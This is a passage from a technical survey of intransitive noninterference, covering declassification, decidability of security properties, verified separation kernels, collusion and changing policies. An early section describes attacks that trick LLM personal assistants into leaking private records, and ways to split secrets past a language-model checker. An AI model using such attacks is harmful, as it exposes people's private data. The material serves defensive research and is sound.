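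Robustness does not limit what D releases. If D published the diary every day without prompting, the attacker would gain nothing by interfering, so D would be robust. A designer therefore needs a separate limit on what D releases. Full robustness can also be too strict, because many services exist to let outsiders choose what to request. Myers and colleagues added an operation called endorsement, which lets a program accept particular outside input as a basis for deciding what to release.

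### When a language model decides

An encryption device can follow a rule that fits in a few lines of code, but deciding whether an email reveals someone's diagnosis requires judgment. Developers of AI agents have begun to use language models to make such decisions.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied personal assistants that hold one person's private records and receive requests from others. Earlier defences told the assistant in its prompt to protect the records. They attacked a defence of this kind that required the assistant to obtain consent before answering any request for information. None of their three attacks looks like such a request. In the first, the attacker asks the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document. In the second, the attacker asks it to delete the false entries from a list, which confirms that the remaining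 entries are true. In the third, the attacker asks for a one-word email reply, while a shared page contains a request for the details.

Their own system, FlowSeal, moves the decision out of the assistant. Ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share something, tracks which protected records the assistant has read, and checks the destination. If the destination is neither approved nor banned, the code sends the relevant records and the proposed text, but not the conversation, to a separate language model call, which returns SAFE or BLOCKED.

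The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked in 105 scenarios, each run three times.

| Attack | Consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| List to clean up | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request split across two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised destination unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. The proof covers the route information takes, but the checker must judge the content. They also measure how much depends on the checker by replacing it while keeping the interceptor in place.

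| Checker | Items leaked, shared-document attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| language model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| approves everything | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| blocks everything | 1.3% | 0% |

All three versions force writes through the same intermediary, so the large differences come from what the intermediary lets through. The 1.3% is odd because a checker that blocks everything cannot make the mistake the theorem allows for. Either some text got around the check, or the language model that scored the leaks made errors. Scoring errors are plausible, since FlowSeal's score rose from 0.5% to as much as 1.0% with a different scoring model.

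FlowSeal also withholds items that it should release. In a test where the owner was willing to consent, it delivered 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences tested. Shim and colleagues attribute this mainly to the assistant asking for consent less often.

*MNC* (Minimum-Necessary Communication; Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) restricts the form of the message instead. For each task, the application's developer supplies a finite set of possible disclosures, from a full explanation down to a bare receipt. The system discards those that break the rules or don't tell the recipient enough, then sends the remaining one with the lowest estimated risk. An agent that arranges a meeting might send the chosen time but not the reason the user is busy at other times. Each disclosure carries a contract that specifies its purpose, recipient, permitted fields and lifetime,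 and whether anyone may forward, log or store it. A reference monitor enforces the contract afterwards.

Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios on each of three small language models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how much more accurately an attacker could guess a secret from the agents' internal messages than from the public result alone. The best of five attackers gained 32.6 percentage points when agents shared everything, 6.3 when a filter only rewrote the text, and 3.5 with MNC. The attacker also gained 3.5 points when the system always sent a bare receipt, without MNC's contracts, so most of the reduction seems to come from restricting the form of the messages.

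The contracts limit how a message can be used after delivery. When Xu and colleagues kept the text the same and tried forbidden uses, such as forwarding a message or retrieving it after it had expired, 99.9% of attempts succeeded with rewriting alone and 0.4% with MNC. A filter on what D passes to L therefore does little to control where the information goes next, unless the system also enforces the arrows out of L.

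These error rates are low for a practical defence, but they do not justify treating the language model as a trusted intermediary in a proof. Chong and van der Meyden's conditions on a labelled arrow cover every reachable state and every action, so a single wrongly approved message violates them. The theorem then guarantees nothing about content, although the system may still force every message through the checker. The list attack on FlowSeal leaked something in 2.4% of runs. If attempts were independent, an attacker who repeated it 29 times would have about an even chance of success. They probably aren't independent, since a checker may fail repeatedly on one kind of secret and never on another.

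An average over test scenarios also doesn't establish robust declassification, because the attacker's requests influence the text that the checker reads, and an attacker can look for wording that the checker misjudges. Shim and colleagues designed their attacks against the earlier, prompt-based defences, and they exclude prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the model to follow. They also point out that someone could split a secret across several messages that each look harmless to the checker.

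A proof can still include an unreliable model if the label on its outgoing arrow describes the most the model could release. A model that writes free text could release everything it has read. If ordinary code accepts only one of 32 meeting times, each message can carry at most five bits, not counting what its timing reveals, however badly the model chooses. But some tasks need more than a receipt. On 400 cases that required evidence drawn from private data, MNC reduced forbidden disclosures from 58.4% to 4.2%, but task success fell from 86.5% to 68.4%. Handing the difficult cases to a trusted broker raised success to 80.4%, but a proof would then have to cover the broker.

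## How compliance is checked in finite models and operating-system kernels

Whether a program can check a finite-state machine for compliance depends on the definition of security. Eggert and colleagues proved that a program can decide P-, IP- and TA-security in time polynomial in the machine's size, but that TO- and ITO-security are undecidable, so no program gives the right answer for every finite machine. Nobody knew whether TA-security was decidable until *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* (2011), by Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues, gave a method.

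### Removing one action

IP-security compares each trace with its ipurge, which may lack many of the trace's actions. The check becomes manageable when it looks for a single action whose removal changes what an observer u sees. If a trace and its ipurge look different to u, then removing the actions that ipurge deletes, one at a time, must change u's observation at some step. The traces just before and after that step differ by only one action, a.

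The search can also ignore every action after a by a domain that dom(a) may affect directly. Take a violation with the fewest actions after a, and suppose that one of those actions, b, belongs to such a domain. No permitted chain leads from b to u, because a could have used the same chain, so b is irrelevant to u as well. Now delete b from both traces. If u's observation changes in either trace, removing b is itself a violation, with fewer actions after b than there were after a. If it changes in neither, removing a is still a violation when b is absent, and again fewer actions follow. Both cases contradict the choice of a violation with the fewest later actions.

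The program runs a separate search for each observer u and each domain v that has no arrow to u. It sorts the machine's states into groups, with each state initially in a group of its own, and then does the following:

1. For every state s and every action a of v, it merges the group of s with the group of s·a.
2. Whenever it merges two groups because of states s and t, it takes each action b of a domain that v may not affect directly, and merges the groups of s·b and t·b.
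3. If u observes different things in two states that it is merging, it reports a violation.

If no search finds a violation, the machine is IP-secure. For example, the disk with room for one file violates the policy H → D → L, where D is an added downgrader, because H can signal to L by filling the disk. The search with u = L and v = H needs two merges.

| Reason for the merge | First state | Second state | L observes |
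|---|---|---|---|
| H may or may not have created a file | disk empty | disk full | nothing in either |
| L now tries to create a file | L's file on the disk | L's attempt refused | success and error |

The program records why it merged each pair, so it can work backwards from the last row to two traces, l and hl. Both have the ipurge l because D never acts, but L observes success after one and an error after the other. An engineer can replay the two runs and see that H influences L without going through D.

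The groups also give new unwinding conditions, with a relation for each pair of u and v instead of one for each observer. Some choice of relations satisfies these conditions exactly when the machine is IP-secure, and checking them doesn't require unfolding the machine. Rushby's conditions failed on the secure machine in which an operator X can cut the line to L. With separate relations, the search for H's influence on L finds no violation. It merges the initial state with the state after h, but never applies d to them because H may affect D.

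In 1995, Pinsky described a polynomial-time procedure for checking IP-security. Eggert and colleagues later found an error in it. Pinsky had argued that the relation the procedure constructs always satisfies output consistency if the system is secure, but it may not when the policy is intransitive.

### Swapping two neighbours

A machine is TA-secure if it is IP-secure and no observer can detect an exchange of two swappable neighbours. The program therefore checks IP-security first. It then takes each observer u and each pair of domains v and w such that v and w have no arrow between them and at least one of them has no arrow to u. For every state s, action a of v and action b of w, it merges the state reached from s by a then b with the state reached from s by b then a. It follows the merged states through later actions as before, but leaves out the actions of any domain that both v and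 w may affect, since that domain could have observed the order of a and b.

The machine with two downgraders passes the first check and fails the second. The search with v = H1 and w = H2 may apply both d1 and d2, because H2 has no arrow to D1 and H1 has no arrow to D2.

| First run | Second run | L observes |
|---|---|---|
| h1 h2 | h2 h1 | 0 and 0 |
| h1 h2 d1 | h2 h1 d1 | 0 and 0 |
| h1 h2 d1 d2 | h2 h1 d1 d2 | 1 and 2 |

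The program returns the two traces in the last row. Every counterexample to TA-security has either this form or the earlier one, in which one run has a single extra action.

### How long the check takes

For a machine with n states, m actions and k domains, Eggert and colleagues give these bounds, up to a constant and a factor that grows so slowly that one can ignore it in practice:

| Property | Running time |
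|---|---|
| P-security | k · m · n |
| IP-security | k² · m · n |
| TA-security | k³ · m · n |

Each merge reduces the number of groups by one, so a search makes fewer than n merges, and each merge leads to at most m further comparisons. P-security needs one search per observer, IP-security one for each pair of domains, and TA-security one for each triple. (The swapping step also tries pairs of actions, so the bound for TA-security seems too low for a machine with many more actions than domains. The time is still polynomial.)

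The earlier procedure for IP-security, by Hadj-Alouane and colleagues in 2005, had a bound of 2^(n · 2ᵏ) for n states and k domains. For ten states and three domains, this is 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, while the new bound is 90 times the number of actions.

The remaining difficulty is the number of states, n, which doubles with every additional bit of memory. A system with one kilobyte of memory has up to 2⁸¹⁹² states. A checker can save space by storing only the current pair of states instead of all the groups, and Eggert and colleagues show that the problem is then about as hard as finding a path through a graph. They also suggest describing sets of states by formulas, but call the performance of this approach unpredictable. In *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels*, Zhao (2015) reports that a prototype checker for a broader class of properties, which compare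 several runs, could not handle even 1,000 states. Automatic checking of this kind is therefore best suited to a small model of a design.

### Why no program can decide TO-security

TO-security lets an intermediary pass on only what it has observed or done. To show that it is undecidable, Eggert and colleagues use the Post correspondence problem, a kind of word puzzle that no program can solve in general. The puzzle consists of two lists of words, and the task is to find a sequence of positions that spells the same text from both lists. Here is an easy one:

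| Position | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | ab |
| 2 | ba | a |

Positions 1 and 2 spell "aba" from either list, as a + ba and as ab + a.

Any such puzzle can be turned into a finite machine with four domains, Writer, Chooser, Clerk and Reader. The policy has the arrows Writer → Clerk, Writer → Reader, Chooser → Clerk and Clerk → Reader. Chooser secretly selects one of the lists at the start. Writer types letters, and whenever they complete a word, Chooser enters that word's position in the list. Clerk sees the positions, but not which list they refer to or how many letters each word has. When Clerk declares the text finished, Reader sees which list was in use, provided all the words and positions matched.

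TO-security lets Reader's observation depend on Writer's letters and on what Clerk has seen. In the example, Writer types a, b, a and Clerk sees positions 1 and 2, whichever list Chooser selected. Reader has the same record in both runs but sees a different list in each, so the machine is not TO-secure. If a puzzle has no solution, the letters and positions always determine the list, so Reader learns nothing new and the machine is TO-secure. A program that could decide TO-security could therefore tell whether any such puzzle has a solution.

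The same machine is TA-secure whether or not the puzzle has a solution, because Clerk was permitted to know Chooser's selection and pass it on. The checks for IP- and TA-security compare two runs that differ by one action or one exchange and otherwise proceed in step, so the search only has to track pairs of states. In the puzzle, one run can get ahead of the other by any number of letters, so no finite memory can keep track of the gap.

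A further reduction shows that ITO-security is also undecidable. Roscoe and Goldsmith had informally described algorithms for checking their test, but these cannot work for the variant with signals, which coincides with ITO-security. Eggert and colleagues therefore take the description to refer to the version that coincides with P-security.

A particular machine can still be proved TO-secure even though the general problem is undecidable. A suitable permission table establishes TO-security if every domain always displays everything it may read. A program can also search for violations by comparing longer and longer traces. It will eventually find a violation if one exists, but if the machine is secure, the search may never end.

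### Why kernel proofs work one step at a time

A separation kernel enforces a policy whose domains are partitions of a single computer. *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017) reports more than 20 implementations in aircraft, military systems and medical devices. The rules for certifying them require formal methods.

Zhao's survey covers about two dozen projects. Most of those concerned with information flow used theorem provers, in which people write a proof and a program checks it. Zhao gives several reasons. Kernels have too many states to search exhaustively, but often only a few thousand lines of code, which makes a full proof feasible. The usual query languages for automatic model checkers are a poor fit because they describe one run at a time, and noninterference requires comparing two.

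Unwinding makes these proofs manageable because developers can prove its conditions separately for each kind of step the machine takes. In a kernel, a step is a change of state that occurs when the kernel handles a system call, an interrupt or a switch between processes. If developers later add a system call, they have to check the new step and may also have to revise the relations that define what each domain can see.

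### Secrets in the initial state

The definitions so far protect only information about which actions a domain has performed, but a kernel or chip may hold a secret before anyone acts. Suppose a smart card contains a secret key from the start, and L has an action that displays it. IP-security compares two runs that begin in the same initial state s₀, and so with the same key. L sees the same key in both runs, so the machine is IP-secure even though L can read the key.

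Von Oheimb closed this gap in 2004 by comparing runs from different states. A machine satisfies *nonleakage* if the following holds for every trace α, observer u and pair of states s and t. If s and t look the same to every domain in sources_u(α), then

obs_u(s·α) = obs_u(t·α).

If only H's view contains the smart card's key, two states that differ only in the key look the same to L. In the trace l, the only source for L is L itself, so nonleakage requires L to observe the same thing after l from both states. The card violates nonleakage because it displays a different key in each case.

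The policy H → D → L still allows the initial key to reach L in the trace hd, because H is a source in that trace. In the trace d, the key may reach L only if it was already in D's view, because H has not acted to pass it on.

*Noninfluence* combines this protection with the older one. Its premise is the same, but it requires that

obs_u(s·α) = obs_u(t·ipurge_u(α)).

Noninfluence allows the two runs to differ both in their initial secrets and in the irrelevant actions they contain. Rushby's three unwinding conditions are enough to prove it. His induction had already established it as an intermediate step, before he set both starting states, s and t, equal to s₀, but von Oheimb was the first to treat it as a security property in its own right. Nonleakage requires slightly less, because an action without an arrow to u may change u's view, as long as it changes it in the same way in any two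 states that looked the same to u before.

Von Oheimb applied a form of nonleakage to the Infineon SLE66, a smart card processor. An earlier analysis had counted a secret as leaked only if its full value appeared on the chip's external interface, which ignored partial leaks. The new proof needed only a policy with a secret and a non-secret domain. It showed that the chip could reveal either one encrypted secret or the encryption key itself. The designers knew about this and had no practical way to prevent it, but the chip locks itself immediately afterwards, so an attacker can't obtain both. The chip also reveals whether certain secret functions are available. Von Oheimb had to assume that the chip's functions do not themselves leak secrets, because the model didn't describe them in enough detail.

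### What the separation-kernel proofs found

Several projects in Zhao's survey uncovered leaks or mistakes that could have caused them. One modelled ARINC 653, the standard that defines how aircraft software communicates with a separation kernel. It found covert channels in the standard and in two open-source kernels that follow it, XtratuM and POK. The developers of PROSPER, a kernel with 750 lines of code, found that it did not clear the processor's registers after starting up. They verified the machine code directly, so their result does not depend on a compiler, but the verification took 21,000 lines of definitions and proof.

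Other projects saved effort by verifying less. The US Naval Research Laboratory spent about 11 weeks verifying a 3,000-line kernel. The team proved that a short specification keeps the partitions' data separate, then matched the code to the specification, leaving out any code that did not correspond to a behaviour in it. This greatly reduced the work. Even the highest level of certification under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, usually allows an informal argument that the code follows the design. Zhao found only two separation kernels that had reached this level, and one was built into a processor.

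The developers of seL4, a small general-purpose kernel, proved a version of nonleakage for intransitive policies that covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. Under this property, if two reachable states agree on the scheduler's private data and on every partition that may pass something to partition p during the next n steps, they must also agree on the contents of p after those steps. According to Zhao, this took 27,756 lines of proof and about 51 person-months, in addition to an earlier proof that the C code follows its specification. To make the property true, the developers gave partitions fixed turns on the processor and required a configuration in which interrupts cannot reach a partition at arbitrary moments. The theorem counts steps, not time, so it does not rule out leaks through how long a step takes. It also does not restrict what a permitted intermediary passes on from its own partition.

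### Letting a solver do the proof

Nickel, a framework by Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues (2018), automated most of this work. Developers write a policy and a specification of the kernel's interface, which gives the exact effect of each system call. Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula, then looks for a state and a step that violate the unwinding conditions. If it finds them, Nickel returns a counterexample. If there are none, the conditions hold in every state, which Z3 establishes without listing the states one by one. Nickel also checks that the implementation follows the specification closely enough to preserve noninterference.

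Checking the interface first makes sense because no implementation can be secure if the interface has a covert channel. For example, suppose a kernel numbers new threads in sequence and the policy forbids any flow from thread T1 to thread T2.

| Calls that create a thread | Numbers that T2 receives |
|---|---|
| T2, then T1, then T2 | 3 and 5 |
| T2, then T2 | 3 and 4 |

Removing T1's call changes what T2 sees. By creating x threads between T2's two calls, T1 can send T2 the number x.

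The labels that are supposed to prevent leaks can also cause one. Suppose the kernel lets a tainted thread, which may hold secret data, send data to an untainted one, but then marks the receiver as tainted too. An untainted thread T2 starts a helper that will send T2 a message if the helper is still untainted. T1, which is tainted, can stop the message by sending the helper data, which taints it. T2 then learns one bit from whether the message arrives, without becoming tainted.

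Nickel's definition differs from Rushby's in two ways that matter for kernels. First, the domain of an action may depend on the state, because the same system call belongs to whichever process is running. Second, purging a trace produces a set of traces in which each irrelevant action may be present or absent, so the definition explicitly covers removing only some of them.

The researchers used Nickel to build and verify NiStar, which they describe as the first formally verified kernel that lets applications set their own rules about where their data may go. They also verified NiKOS, a small kernel that isolates processes from one another, and reproduced three known covert channels in ARINC 653. They report that the proofs required little manual work. The results apply only to single-processor computers that handle one call at a time, and they don't cover physical effects such as timing,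 sound and energy use.

The policy for NiKOS has arrows in both directions between the scheduler and each process, but none between two ordinary processes. Under a literal reading of the trace definition, this policy forbids very little. The kernel has to switch from process p1 to process p2 before p2 can act, and the switch counts as an action of the scheduler. By the time p2 next observes anything, a permitted chain already connects it to everything p1 did. The isolation must therefore come from the unwinding relations, especially from how little the scheduler's view contains. If that view includes only which process runs next, a switch cannot bring p1's data into p2's view. The scheduler's view therefore needs to be checked as carefully as the policy before relying on such a proof.

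### Cheaper proofs

Proofs have become much easier to produce since these kernels were verified. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such work used to take years of expert effort. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, reports that the proofs total 180 million lines. At seL4's rate of about 540 lines per person-month, they would have taken more than 27,000 person-years. The comparison is very rough, since machine-written proofs may be much longer than necessary.

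The properties that Anthropic describes are also simpler than noninterference. For example, the property that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size concerns one run at a time. But unwinding reduces noninterference to conditions on single steps, which people already prove with the same kinds of tools, so kernel proofs will probably take less work too.

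Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are particularly well suited to writing proofs, because a small, reliable program rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. The check catches mistakes in the proof but not in the statement it proves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

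A single wrong choice can make a nonleakage theorem worthless. Suppose a person or language model includes the smart card's secret key in L's view. Two states with different keys then look different to L from the start, so the definition no longer requires L to observe the same thing in both. A card that displays its key to L would satisfy the definition, and the proof checker would correctly accept the proof.

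## What happens with chance, collusion and a changing set of components

A proof can also be misleading because its model leaves something out. Most of the definitions so far assume that the machine is deterministic, that components exchange information only through the machine, and that the policy and the set of components never change. Real systems lose messages at random, run programs whose owners talk to each other, and replace components without shutting down.

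### How a secure specification can lead to an insecure implementation

In a nondeterministic machine, an action taken in a given state can lead to any of several next states, sometimes because the outcome is random and sometimes because the designer has left a decision to the programmer.

Decisions left to the programmer cause the refinement paradox. Suppose H has a secret bit, the policy has no arrow from H, and the specification allows L's action to return either 0 or 1. L could get either answer whatever H's bit is, so L learns nothing from the answer. Now suppose a programmer writes code that returns H's bit. The code only does what the specification allows, so it is a correct implementation by the usual standard, but L learns the secret.

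Refinement, which turns a specification into an implementation, usually removes some of the behaviours that the specification allows. Van der Meyden, citing a 1989 paper by Jacob, describes it as folklore that refinement does not preserve security properties. Jacob's remedy was to build a system that does its job, then keep deleting behaviours until it is secure. This process may never finish, and the resulting system may be useless. Roscoe's approach requires everything L sees to be determined in advance. Refinement preserves this property because the programmer has no choice left that could affect L, but the requirement also rules out many legitimate systems. Later researchers tried to separate undecided choices from real randomness, so that an implementation may settle the choices but must keep the randomness.

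### Possible histories instead of single observations

*Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems* (Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2012) extends TA-security to nondeterministic machines. In these machines, one trace can give a domain several possible views, where a view is the domain's history of actions and observations. The paper's basic definition, nTA-security, requires that if two traces give a domain u the same ta record, they also give u the same set of possible views.

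The definition has to use whole views because the last observation is no longer enough. In one of their machines, where L may learn nothing about H, L acts twice and sees a number each time:

| Trace | Numbers that L may see |
|---|---|
| l l | 1 then 2, or 2 then 1 |
| h l l | 1 then 1, or 2 then 2 |

The last number can be 1 or 2 in both cases, so a test of final observations detects no problem. But if L remembers the first number, it knows whether H acted. In a deterministic machine, testing the final observation and testing the whole sequence of observations give the same result. Engelhardt and colleagues point out that von Oheimb's nondeterministic definition uses only the final observation.

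Even comparing whole views can miss an influence. In another of their machines, L's first action leads at random to one of two states. In the first state, L's next action returns 0 if H has acted in the meantime and 1 if not. In the second, it returns 0 or 1 at random. L could see either number whether or not H acts, so the sets of possible views are the same and the machine is nTA-secure. But in the first state, H fully controls which number L sees. If both random choices are even, L sees 0 three times out of four when H acts and one time out of four when it doesn't.

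Engelhardt and colleagues address this with persistence, which requires the definition to hold from every state the machine can reach, not just the initial state. The first of the two states then fails. But a persistent definition still covers only what is possible, not how likely it is. If H's action raised L's chance of seeing a 1 from 1% to 99%, the machine would still pass, because L could see a 1 or not see one both before and after the action.

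### Components that compare notes

Chance also makes collusion matter. Suppose H, L1 and L2 have no arrows between them, and L1 and L2 each have an action that displays a bit.

| Trace | What L1 and L2 may observe at the end |
|---|---|
| l1 l2 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 |
| h l1 l2 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 |

L1 and L2 each see a random bit that reveals nothing about H on its own. If they compare bits by telephone, they learn whether H has acted. A computer system can't prevent the call, but a secure one should ensure that even their combined observations don't reveal H's actions.

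Engelhardt and colleagues prove that in a deterministic machine, protecting each domain separately also protects against colluding groups. In such a machine, a domain's ta record fixes exactly what the domain sees, so two traces that give every member of a group the same record also give every member the same view. This argument fails when the machine uses random bits, because the bits can be related to each other in a way that depends on the secret.

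For many cases, Eggert and van der Meyden suggest removing the randomness by treating the coin as another domain. If the coin has arrows to L1 and L2, one compares runs in which it falls the same way. H's action then changes the bit of at least one of L1 and L2, so ordinary TA-security already rejects the machine. This approach is too strict for encryption, though. If the device hides H's message by combining it with a random key that L never sees, L learns nothing, but the approach still rejects the device because, for any fixed key, a different message gives L a different ciphertext.

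Engelhardt and colleagues define two kinds of protection against groups, which differ in when the members talk:

- Against a post-hoc coalition, whose members compare their views after the run is over, the set of possible combinations of views may depend only on the members' separate ta records. This suits a cloud service that returns results only at the end.
- Against a runtime coalition, whose members talk after every step, the group's joint view may depend only on a joint ta record, which also contains the order of the members' own actions.

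Security against one kind of coalition does not imply security against the other, although the second kind may seem stronger. Suppose L2 presses a button, after which a light in front of L1 may come on at once or stay off. If it stays off, a later action by H may switch it on. If L1 and L2 compare notes the next day, they know only that L2 pressed the button and that the light came on at some point, which could have happened without H. If they were on the telephone throughout, they would notice the delay between the button press and the light, and would know that H had acted. The machine is therefore secure against the first kind of coalition but not the second.

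A machine can also be secure against a coalition that communicates at runtime but insecure against one whose members meet only afterwards, because the runtime coalition is allowed to know more. Some machines produce a pair of observations that is possible only if one member acted before the other. Learning this order from the machine is a violation for members who meet only afterwards, but not for members who talked throughout, because they already knew it.

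### A check on the permission table

None of these definitions is easy to check directly, but Engelhardt and colleagues show that one condition on permissions can establish them all. Rushby used the same condition for deterministic machines. It requires the policy to contain u → v whenever u may alter an object that v may observe.

The condition is sufficient only if the randomness is local. Each object has its own random choice, which may depend only on the action and that object's current value, and the choices at different objects are independent. The reference monitor assumptions also change slightly, so that an object's new value may depend on its own old value and random choice, and on the values and random choices of objects that the acting domain may observe.

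One example is an unreliable channel. A sender puts messages in an input queue, a buffer moves them to an output queue but may lose some, and a receiver collects the rest.

| Component | May observe | May alter |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | its own memory | its own memory, input queue |
| Buffer | both queues | both queues |
| Receiver | output queue, its own memory | output queue, its own memory |

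The sender alters the input queue and the buffer observes it, so the policy must include Sender → Buffer. The output queue requires arrows in both directions between the buffer and the receiver. The receiver may not observe any object that the sender may alter, so everything must pass through the buffer. The choice between delivering and losing a message belongs to the output queue alone. The channel is therefore secure against both kinds of coalition from every state it can reach.

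The machine with the two related bits cannot pass this check. H's action must leave a trace that later affects L1's or L2's bit, so it must alter an object that one of them may observe, but the policy has no arrow from H to either.

The proof uses a version of Rushby's unwinding conditions for groups of domains. If two states look the same to a group and to the acting domain, then for every possible result of an action in one state, the other state must have a possible result that looks the same to the group. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They also protect only information about actions, so they don't cover a key that the machine draws at random for H. Engelhardt and colleagues leave open how to extend TO- and ITO-security to such secrets.

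### Guessing a bit

For probabilities, Backes and Pfitzmann, in *Intransitive Non-Interference for Cryptographic Purposes* (2003), turn noninterference into a guessing game. H receives a random bit b at the start of the run and tries to get it to L, who then guesses b. L can always be right half the time by luck. There are three levels of security:

- perfect: L is right with probability at most 1/2;
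- statistical: L may do better than 1/2 by some small amount, which depends on a security parameter k such as the length of a key;
- computational: everyone involved is limited to polynomial-time computation, and L's advantage must become smaller than 1/Q(k) for every positive polynomial Q as k grows.

The game detects the biased display that possibility-based definitions miss. If H acts when b is 1 and does nothing when b is 0, L guesses b correctly 99% of the time. The computational version can also accept real encryption, even though a sufficiently powerful attacker could always break it by trying every key.

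If the policy is H → T → L, the game doesn't work unchanged, because T is allowed to pass the bit on. Backes and Pfitzmann give two replacements. The first, blocking non-interference, requires that whatever H and L do, T could act so that L can only guess the bit. Their example is a company whose chief executive does not want to hear from ordinary customers. An ordinary customer can reach the chief executive through the secretary, or by persuading a favoured customer to vouch for them. The secretary alone can't block the second route, so the definition considers both intermediaries together. In general, it requires that the members of every *cut*, a set of intermediaries that includes at least one from every path between H and L, can stop the bit even if all the other intermediaries help H.

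Backes and Pfitzmann consider blocking too coarse because T may be able to stop a flow of information without being able to judge its content. Their second definition, recognition non-interference, requires that if L can guess the bit b, T could also have guessed it from what T saw. Suppose H and L share a secret key, and T forwards an encrypted bit that it cannot read. L recovers b and T does not, so this transfer violates the requirement. TO-security is violated when a downgrader forwards an attachment without opening it, but here opening it would not help because T lacks the key.

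With two intermediaries, H can send the bit b to L without either intermediary recognizing it, and without a shared key. H tosses a coin and sends the result to T1. It then sends b to T2 if the coin showed 0, or the opposite of b if it showed 1. Each intermediary sees a perfectly random bit, but L can combine the two and recover b. This is secret sharing, as with the two related displays, except that the intermediaries now hold the pieces and the receiver combines them. Checking each intermediary separately would miss the leak, so Backes and Pfitzmann use graph theory to handle several intermediaries.

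Cryptographers often prove a property for an idealised system and then show that users and attackers cannot distinguish the real system from it. Backes and Pfitzmann prove that non-interference, as they define it, carries over to the real system, so the refinement paradox does not arise. But their definitions may be too weak. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that, unlike the trace-based definitions, they place no limit on what flows after the intermediaries' first transmission. If so, one approval would be enough for all later messages, even under a policy that requires approval of each one.

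### Policies that change while the system runs

*Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference* (Leslie, 2006) gives the example of a web server in which H handles classified requests and L handles unclassified ones. An administrator wants to replace H with a new version, H′, without interrupting the service. A configuration task C copies H's data to H′, so the policy temporarily gains the arrows H → C and C → H′. The administrator then removes H → C, but C may still have classified data in its memory. If C later upgrades L, that data can reach unclassified clients, even though none of the successive policies has a path from H through C to the new L.

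Leslie handles such cases by making the policy part of the machine's state and having *sources* use the arrows in force at each action. Suppose the policy has A → B until an administrator's action p replaces it with B → C. In the trace a p b, A's action can reach B before p, and B can pass it to C after p. In the trace p a b, A's action can't reach B, because p has already removed A → B.

It is less clear what to do after deleting an action that would have changed the policy. Eggert, Schnoor and Wilke (2012) show in *Noninterference with Local Policies* that an insecure machine counts as secure under Leslie's answer. In their example, an administrator A is not allowed to affect anyone, and H may affect L until A performs the action *a*. L observes 1 after the trace *h* and 0 after *ah*, so when L observes 1, it knows that A has not acted.

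Leslie's purge deletes a from ah, but still applies the policy that a brought into force to h. That policy has no arrow from H to L, so h is deleted too. L observes 0 after both ah and the empty trace, so the machine passes the test. Eggert and colleagues instead evaluate the remaining actions as if a had never happened, so the purge of ah is h. L observes 1 after h but 0 after ah, so the machine fails.

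On this view the arrow H → L is useless, because if H ever used it, L would learn that A had not acted, which the rest of the policy forbids. For transitive policies, Eggert and colleagues prove that deleting all such useless arrows doesn't change which machines are secure. Intransitive policies are harder. Checking a machine against a changing intransitive policy is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist, whereas checking it against a fixed policy takes polynomial time. The difficulty grows mainly with the number of domains, not the number of states, so small designs remain manageable. It largely disappears if each domain may always know which others can currently affect it.

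### What an arrow permits and what its absence forbids

Eggert and van der Meyden returned to the problem in 2016, starting from TA-security instead of IP-security. They found that a changing policy can have two reasonable readings. On the permissive reading, an arrow allows the flow regardless of the rest of the policy. On the prohibitive reading, a missing arrow forbids the flow, and this can override an arrow elsewhere.

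In one example, a policy authority P has one action, p, which adds the arrow A → B. P has no arrow to A or B. B observes 0 until A acts after p, and 1 from then on.

| Trace | Arrow A → B when a happens | B's record, permissive | B's record, prohibitive | B observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | ε | ε | 0 |
| pa | yes | (ε, ε, a) | ε | 1 |

The machine is secure on the permissive reading, because A was allowed to inform B when A acted, and B learned that A acted. It is insecure on the prohibitive reading, because the two traces differ only in P's action, and B can tell them apart even though no path leads from P to B.

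Both readings build records by the same rules as TA-security. The permissive reading adds to u's record whenever the acting domain has an arrow to u at that moment. The prohibitive reading does so only if the two domains could establish that the arrow is there by pooling everything they are allowed to know. A and B are not allowed to know about p, so they can't establish that p added the arrow, and the prohibitive reading adds nothing to B's record.

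The readings always agree if the policy is *local*, meaning that the combined information of any two domains determines whether one may currently affect the other. Apart from policies with arrows out of domains that never act, this is the only case in which they agree for every machine. Adding an arrow P → A would make the example policy local, because A would then have information about whether its own permission had started. A policy is also local if only one authority can change it and that authority may send information to every domain.

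Where they disagree, the permissive reading has an awkward property: giving a domain more permission can make a secure machine insecure. In another example from the same paper, B observes 1 after the trace aba and 0 after baa. At first, A has an arrow to B just before the last action of aba, but not just before the last action of baa. The final a therefore enters B's record in one case and not in the other, so B may observe different things. Now add the missing arrow. The final a enters B's record in both cases, and the two records become identical:

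((ε, ε, b), (ε, ε, a), a).

B must then observe the same thing after both traces, but it does not. This never happens under the prohibitive reading, where every policy has an equivalent local one. A local policy is therefore the safer choice for a designer, even if it means telling a component when its permissions change. If the change must stay secret, for instance because an investigator has quietly cut off a suspect, the prohibitive reading is the one that protects it.

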